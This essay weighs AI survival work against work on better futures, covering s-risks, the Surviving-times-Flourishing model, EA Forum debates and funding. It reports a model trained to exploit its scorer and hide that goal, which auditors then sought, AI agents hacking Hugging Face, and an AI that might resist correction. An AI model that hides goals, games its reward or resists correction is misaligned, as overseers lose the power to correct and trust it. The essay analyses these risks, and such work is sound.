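Some futures could be far worse than empty ones. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor called for more work on these s-risks. A sadistic dictator with obedient AI is one possible cause. Another is an AI with almost the right values, which the essayist Brian Tomasik argues in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* could be worse than one with no interest in human values.

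An AI that wanted only paperclips would have little reason to create conscious beings for their own sake. An AI with nearly human values might fill the galaxies with them, so a mistake about how they should live could affect all of them. For instance, the AI might care about keeping people alive but not about whether they were happy or free to die.

A small programming error can also make a system with a good description of human preferences pursue the opposite. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a language model's reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that people had rated lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The incident was harmless, but it shows that a system can need a fairly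 good measure of what people want before it can aim at the opposite. It is weak evidence of how likely such a mistake is in a far more capable system, which would go through much more testing.

An AI that cares about people gives others a reason to threaten those people. Nobody could extort a paperclip maximiser by threatening to torture a billion simulated people, but an aligned AI might give in, or it might refuse and see the threat carried out.

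Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits of alignment depends on the probabilities and on how bad the suffering would be. Suppose that a research programme raises the chance of full success by Δp and the chance of a disastrous near miss by Δq, and that without either the future would be worth nothing. If success is worth V and a near miss is worth −S, the programme does good when

Δp × V > Δq × S.

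If an alignment programme adds ten percentage points to the chance of success and a tenth of a point to the chance of a near miss, it is worthwhile unless the near miss is more than 100 times as bad as success is good. Someone who thinks a life of agony is about as bad as a life of bliss is good could easily support the programme, while someone who gives suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness might oppose it.

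Maxipok is the rule that we should maximise the chance of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. People who give suffering priority can accept all of Bostrom's estimates and still reject this rule, because a future without existential catastrophe could contain an enormous amount of suffering. Suppose a surviving civilisation would contain 1,000 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Most people would call that a wonderful future, but it has negative value if a unit of suffering counts for more than 1,000 units of happiness. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

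This doesn't mean they should want humanity to die out. Their moral view might be mistaken, and causing extinction would violate the rights and wishes of nearly everyone alive. They can instead try to make surviving futures less cruel, which almost everyone else would welcome.

A common reply to the near-miss argument is that an AI with nearly the right values would want to find and correct its remaining mistakes, as Yudkowsky hoped. This could work if the AI cares about getting its values right, but an AI with a reversed goal would not want to change it. Less alignment doesn't reliably mean less suffering, though, because an AI that is indifferent to us might still build workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that such an AI might simulate conscious minds to study them, and that a well-designed superintelligence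 could prevent suffering from other causes.

Some kinds of alignment work are less exposed to near misses. Yudkowsky has recommended keeping early systems far from any design in which a small error could cause an outcome worse than extinction. An AI that performs limited tasks, without a complete model of human values as its goal, has less that an error could invert. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about in addition to its real goals, so that anyone threatening it has reason to target the harmless thing. This works only if the threatener believes the AI cares about the surrogate goal, and nobody knows whether a powerful AI would keep such a goal.

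### Which alignment work helps with these dangers?

Alignment research includes many methods, and some that make an AI takeover less likely help a would-be dictator.

| Measure | Effect on the risk of an AI takeover | Effect on the risk of a human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI follow instructions more reliably | Reduces it | Can increase it, if a few people give the instructions |
| Testing for hidden goals and loyalties | Reduces it | Reduces it |
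| Keeping records of what AI systems do | Reduces it | Reduces it if outsiders can see the records |
| Training AI to refuse to help with coups | May increase it slightly, if the AI becomes harder to correct | Reduces it |
| Sharing the most capable AI among several groups | Can increase it, if rivals become careless | Reduces it |

Better obedience may do little to prevent gradual disempowerment if competition is what pushes people aside, and it could speed up the process by making AI safe enough to use everywhere. Honesty is more useful, because people need to know when they are losing control. Honesty also helps more with moral error. Obedience preserves whatever values people already have, whereas an AI that explains the best objections to their plans gives them a chance to reconsider. Reliable alignment helps prevent s-risks that arise from mistakes and accidents, but it does nothing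 to restrain a cruel owner and may give him better tools.

Testing for hidden loyalties has the clearest double benefit, and some evidence suggests it can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the hidden goal. The fourth team could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and didn't find it. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty could limit auditors to the same customer access, so outside inspectors may need a legal right to examine the model's internal workings and training data.

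## How should effort be divided between survival and better futures?

Audits for hidden loyalties can help against both rogue machines and human tyrants. Most projects help more with one kind of failure than another, so donors and researchers have to choose where the next dollar or year of work should go. MacAskill and Trammell's 2025 model, which Forethought published, reduces that choice to two numbers:

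expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

S, for Surviving, is the chance that nothing this century locks us into a future worth almost nothing. F, for Flourishing, is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid that, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. "Almost nothing" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero on this scale, so a takeover by AIs that create almost nothing of value counts against S even if they kill nobody.

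The full product would also include the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that our actions can't affect that chance, so it multiplies the value of every option by the same number and doesn't change how they compare. This simplifies the calculation, but it undervalues anything that keeps people safe for a very long time. A treaty that prevented wars for ten thousand years would be valued only for the risk it removed before 2100.

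### What is one percentage point worth?

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, figures he calls close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

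Nobody can solve a whole problem, though, and Flourishing is much further from a perfect score than Surviving is. For small changes, one more point of Surviving adds F points to the value of the future, while one more point of Flourishing adds S points. In MacAskill's example, one more point of Surviving raises that value from 8% to 8.1%, while one more point of Flourishing raises it to 8.8%, eight times the gain.

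The ratio grows from 8 to 36 if we compare equal fractions of the two problems, because one per cent of the missing Flourishing is 0.9 points, whereas one per cent of the risk to survival is 0.2 points. Comparing points is more useful if a point is about equally hard to gain in each area, and comparing fractions is more useful if the same fraction of each problem is about equally hard to solve. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare fractions, and by that measure they think the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

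| Surviving | Flourishing | Value of a point of Flourishing, in points of Surviving | Value of solving all of Flourishing, compared with all of Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The first row describes someone who expects alignment to fail but thinks a surviving civilisation would do fairly well. For that person, a point of Surviving is worth five points of Flourishing, and fully solving Surviving would do nine times as much good as fully solving Flourishing.

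Both measures change direction where S equals F, so pessimism about alignment is not enough to justify putting survival first. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving but expects a surviving future to achieve only 5% of what it could should still value a point of Flourishing twice as much as a point of Survival. To reverse MacAskill's result, a person must put S below F. Yudkowsky's pass-fail view easily meets that condition, because on that view alignment will probably fail, but success would bring us close to the best possible future. People who share his fears about AI but not his optimism about success may not meet it.

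### How much does the present risk from AI matter?

Estimates of S differ widely. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) collected voters' comments from the EA Forum's debate about extinction. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% unless people intervene, while another participant put the chance of "doom" within 20 years at about 0.5%.

Current AI systems already provide some evidence about misalignment. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. This is more worrying than a failure in a laboratory test because it involved a real company and agents working together. But the hack was far less serious than permanent control of the world, and it's hard to infer the probability of such control from it.

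Such evidence could change someone's priorities if they already expect Flourishing to be high. As a rough illustration, suppose an incident like this is twice as likely if we are heading for a takeover as it is otherwise. Someone who started with a 20% risk of takeover should then raise it to 33%, which lowers their chance of survival from 80% to 67%. If they expect Flourishing to be 10%, the value of a point of Flourishing falls from eight points of Surviving to 6.7, so Flourishing still ranks first. If they expect Flourishing to be 75%, a point of Flourishing goes from being worth slightly more than a point of Surviving to slightly less, so the ranking reverses.

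New evidence about misalignment should therefore change priorities most for people who expect the future to go well if humanity survives. For everyone else, a higher risk is an excellent reason to spend more on safety in total, but it may not change whether a percentage point of improvement is worth more in survival or in better futures.

### Are the worlds we save worse than average?

The figures so far treat S and F as unrelated. MacAskill and Trammell argue that the two are probably related, because a world that narrowly avoids disaster is likely to be badly run in other ways.

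In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%. A badly run one has a 38% risk and Flourishing of only 1%. The average risk is 20% and average Flourishing is 10%, as before. But if we learn that our work has prevented a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to

38 ÷ (38 + 2) = 95%.

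Expected Flourishing then falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Removing the entire 20% risk would add 0.38% of the best feasible value, about a fifth of the 2% calculated earlier.

This discount applies only to risks that are higher in badly run worlds. A large asteroid is equally likely to hit a well-run world or a badly run one, so a programme that deflected one would save worlds with an average Flourishing of 10%. The discount for misalignment depends on why alignment fails. If the main cause is reckless competition that a better-run world would have prevented, the discount could be large. If alignment is so difficult that even careful developers and wise governments often fail, the worlds we save would be nearly as good as the average.

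MacAskill and Trammell also acknowledge an argument in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how much useful thinking the best possible software could get out of a given amount of computation. If it could get a great deal, AI may become dangerous very quickly, but the same computers could also support far more value, so the most dangerous worlds would also be the most worth saving. In the example, if a badly run world could produce ten times as much value from the same resources, most of the discount would disappear. They think this argument is weaker than their own because they doubt that the links are strong, but they call the matter debatable.

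How we reduce the risk can also affect how good the surviving world is. One voter in Tremlett's thread mentioned the argument that any large reduction would take a lot of coordination, which would probably make the world better in other respects. If so, a world saved by a good international agreement is no longer the badly run world of the example, though one saved by a technical fix that nobody outside one company understands may still be.

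### Does greater neglect make up for greater difficulty?

As Beckstead argued in 2013, the value of extra work on a problem depends on how neglected and difficult the problem is, as well as how big it is. If each doubling of the money spent on a problem solves the same fraction of it, then an extra dollar achieves ten times as much in an area with a tenth of the funding, other things being equal. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving.

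Their reason is that most people don't want to die. As people learn how dangerous AI and engineered diseases are, they should want governments to spend far more on safety. Very few people care whether somebody makes good use of distant galaxies, and that is unlikely to change. Some topics that look crowded also contain neglected problems. Many people work against autocracy, for example, but very few study how to prevent a coup that relies on AI.

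One voter in the discussion thread doubted that concern for the future was so rare, since environmentalists, libertarians and almost every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. His reply is fair when applied to digital minds or the ownership of stars, but less convincing for democracy, since ordinary political work may well influence who controls advanced AI.

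MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra work can make. They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, for several reasons:

- It is easier to act on people's existing fear of death than to persuade them to care about something new. Some may actively resist, for example if giving AI systems rights would cost them money.
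- A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules for space or for digital minds usually need governments to agree.
- Many of the decisions will come later, when AI can do much more of the work and today's research may be out of date.

They conclude that neglect and difficulty roughly cancel out. If we combine these guesses with their estimate that the problem of Flourishing is 100 times larger, an extra dollar for Flourishing does between 10 and 1,000 times as much good as one for Surviving. Their overall conclusion, that the two are "in the same ballpark", is far more modest. MacAskill says doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that Flourishing comes first. That caution is sensible, but it shows that he doesn't fully rely on these estimates.

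One of their arguments for optimism is that problems usually differ less in tractability than in size or neglect. If doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it, then solving 10% of a problem ten times harder takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think few problems are much harder than this, though time travel is one because nobody knows where to begin.

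This argument doesn't cover work that could do harm. A reform that is 51% likely to help, and would otherwise do equal harm, is a fiftieth as effective as one that is sure to help. Tremlett, who organised the debate, worried about this too, noting that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him today.

The history of AI safety is a better argument for optimism. MacAskill and Trammell were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, since there was almost nowhere to work or donate beyond MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Researchers then worked on smaller versions of the problem in existing systems, and the field grew. People could do the same for Flourishing by studying what values today's AI systems should have, or by setting rules for asteroid mining that could become a precedent for how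 people later divide the stars. However, AI safety is a single case, and supporters of the argument chose it after it had succeeded.

### Can anyone shape the futures in which we survive?

The bluntest objection concerns tractability. David Manheim raised it in "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?", a March 2025 post listed on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page. He wrote in the discussion thread that there might be something meaningful to discuss about futures where we survive if we had a tractable way to do anything with future AI systems.

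If he is right, the same difficulty is a serious problem for alignment, which also requires people to influence what future AI systems do. His argument would then favour delaying those systems over either kind of research. Improving the future also includes work that doesn't rely on controlling an AI's values. For example, laws against one person commanding an automated army might fail, but for political reasons.

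Tremlett's doubts were narrower. He was sceptical that we could choose a superintelligence's values, because we don't understand present models well and their written answers may not reveal their goals. Even if we could choose, he thought basic efforts to control the AI would already include every uncontroversial value he knew of, and people would pursue those efforts mainly to avoid extinction.

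New work on Flourishing may also have too little time to matter. AI safety took many years to build up, and MacAskill and Trammell accept that the new work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. A 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before the work has any effect would only halve its expected value, and the chance would have to be 87.5% to cancel an eightfold advantage. But rushed work is also more likely to be bad. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best research on improving the future, but expected most of what people would do with extra resources to be confused or doomed, and thought this was less true of AI safety.

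Survival is also easier to agree on. Ozzie Gooen worried that efforts to improve the future can look like a contest, because if utilitarians capture another 5% of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less. Reducing the risk of death threatens almost nobody's values. But this broad support also makes survival less neglected. If public support makes a dollar five times as effective and brings in ten times as much money, the next dollar does half as much good as it would without that support. Agreement matters most for treaties and laws, which many people must accept, and less for a small research project, which needs only one funder.

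### What did the debates of 2025 and 2026 find?

Existential Choices Debate Week ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Voters used a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement to rate a statement about which work does more good "on the margin". The statement ranked making "our extinction" less likely above raising the value of the futures in which we survive. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) explained that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two goals, and that futures under an immortal dictator counted under "value" rather than extinction.

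*Best of: Existential Choices Week* shows the final vote as a picture, with no average or breakdown in the text, so the comments are more informative. Many people who favoured reducing extinction said they didn't know of good ways to improve the future. Buck, for instance, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. People who favoured improving the future often said that total extinction was very unlikely, that few people worked on making the future better, or that a surviving civilisation might spread factory farming or other suffering.

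Even an exact result would be hard to interpret, because voters didn't agree on what the statement meant. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against prioritising extinction because "our" referred to all Earth-originating intelligent life, but he also said that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. Another participant thought Cotton-Barratt must have read the scale backwards. William Kiely chose to ignore the definition, which he said completely changed the ordinary meaning, and voted fairly strongly in favour. Their votes were far apart, but their views on AI may have been much closer.

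Tremlett considered changing the definition during the week so that a takeover by AIs with no moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to settle what was morally valuable before they could agree on what counted as extinction. Colbourn thought we could learn little from the votes without each voter's estimate of the risk. The voters were also forum users who chose to take part. In *Propose a debate topic, I'll run one*, the organiser later advised picking statements likely to split the community, so a close result would have been partly due to the choice of question.

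Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) brought the subject back to the EA Forum in April by featuring Forethought's essays, with Moorhouse answering questions. It drew much less discussion than the 2025 debate. A list of that week's posts shows seven comments on the main thread, compared with 175 in 2025, and none on five of the six essays. The essays had been public since August 2025, so the low counts may reflect the event more than readers' opinions.

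A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone so pessimistic about surviving futures would not want to pause AI immediately. A pause would give people time to work out how AI systems should reason about ethics, before companies built systems that told users what they wanted to hear. Another participant replied that an international pause in two years would be better, perhaps ten times better, because AI could by then help with the research. Both agreed that more time could be useful for Flourishing as well as for survival. However, a later pause would require everyone to recognise the right moment and act on it.

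Another participant thought that people might change themselves and their descendants so much that we should expect the future to be neutral. This matters for the two-factor model, which works as intended only if F is positive. If F were −5%, each extra point of Surviving would lower the expected value of the future, while each extra point of Flourishing would still raise it. Moorhouse answered that the essays had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill didn't consider them very unlikely.

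A third compared society to a ship and suggested that, if we will probably never reach the narrow target, we should improve the ship and head for better waters instead of aiming at one small island. MacAskill's similar idea of "viatopia" is a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best futures, whatever those turn out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, many moral views, many options still open and a thoughtful way of making major decisions. People can work on any of these without knowing what the best future looks like.

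### Where do money and people go now?

Spending on AI safety is growing very quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, so about a third went to AI.

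*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main funders. Its figures are often best guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
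| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders, the total comes to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. (The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving is an estimate from public grants, and covers a different set of grants from the funder's own $351 million.)

None of these totals separates survival from better futures, but funding specifically for better futures is much smaller. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought planned a 2026 budget of $4.1 million with about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million with about 16. The larger budget is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2–4 million for a separate "Freedom Track", which supports aims such as letting different territories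 govern technology differently.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It covers twelve areas, from autonomous weapons to AI that follows the law, and says that too few people work directly on the problem. Funders outside the longtermist community also support related work. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a $500,000 grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on civil rights and liberties. Such grants may improve the long-run future even if nobody involved is thinking about it.

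The workforce is similarly unbalanced. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second in its list of problems. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because the field is so young and badly executed plans could backfire. It makes an exception for people who are well placed to help.

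These figures are consistent with the guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but they can't confirm it. The ratio depends heavily on which category we put alignment work in when it also affects who holds power, and on whether we count ordinary support for democracy.

### What would a better division look like?

During the Highlight Week, somebody asked how far the present division of resources was from the best one, and whether funders should radically cut work on biological or nuclear risks. The two-factor model can give a rough answer. Let x be spending on Surviving and y spending on Flourishing, and suppose that each doubling in an area adds a fixed amount of value, a or b. An extra dollar then adds value in proportion to a/x in the first area and b/y in the second. The best division makes these equal, so

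y ÷ x = b ÷ a.

We can use neglect to see which area needs more money now, but it doesn't affect the division to aim for. That depends only on how much value is at stake in each area and what fraction of the problem would be solved by doubling spending. The table shows the share of spending Flourishing should get if, as MacAskill and Trammell guess, it is 10 or 100 times less tractable than Survival.

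| Surviving | Flourishing | Share for Flourishing if it is 10 times less tractable | Share if it is 100 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 80% | 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 95% | 5% | 97% | 78% |

On MacAskill's example figures, work on Flourishing should eventually get at least a quarter of the money. For someone who expects alignment to fail but thinks survivors would do well, its tiny current share may already be about right. The right split also depends heavily on tractability, which nobody has measured.

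This calculation is a poor guide to next year's budget, because a field with a few dozen researchers can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars well. Even in AI safety, Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, not money. The calculation also doesn't imply that funders should cut their work on pandemics, since total spending is rising so fast that they could increase the share for Flourishing many times over while still spending more on survival every year. MacAskill and Trammell think personal fit will often decide which kind of work an individual should do, because a good portfolio needs significant work of both kinds.

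### Which work serves both aims?

The division matters less for projects that improve S and F together. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that few interventions differ predictably in which of the two they help, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate people. The second worry depends on the audience, but the aims do overlap a good deal. A contributor on the EA Forum also thought that work aimed only at improving the future had less leverage than work with mixed purposes.

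This kind of overlap needn't be a suspicious coincidence. Dan Keys, commenting under Tremlett's announcement, compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it would probably make your life worse if it didn't.

Besides audits for hidden loyalties, several other kinds of work fit this description:

- Better AI tools for reasoning and forecasting could help people to notice dangers early, and to make wiser decisions about values and institutions afterwards.
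- Agreements that slow a reckless race give developers time for safety work and give everyone else time to decide what AI should be for.
- Careful choice of an AI's values could improve the future if alignment succeeds, and might also make the result less bad if the AI takes control anyway.

The last of these can also make the two aims conflict. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and also to be "corrigible", which means letting people correct it or switch it off. An AI with strong values of its own may be more likely to resist correction. Suppose giving it such values raises Flourishing by 0.1 percentage points but lowers Surviving by 0.5. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, the change adds 0.08 points of value and loses 0.05, so it is worth making. With Surviving at 10% and Flourishing at 50%, it adds 0.01 and loses 0.25, so it is not. People who disagree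 about the levels of Surviving and Flourishing can fund the same audits but may want developers to build different kinds of AI.
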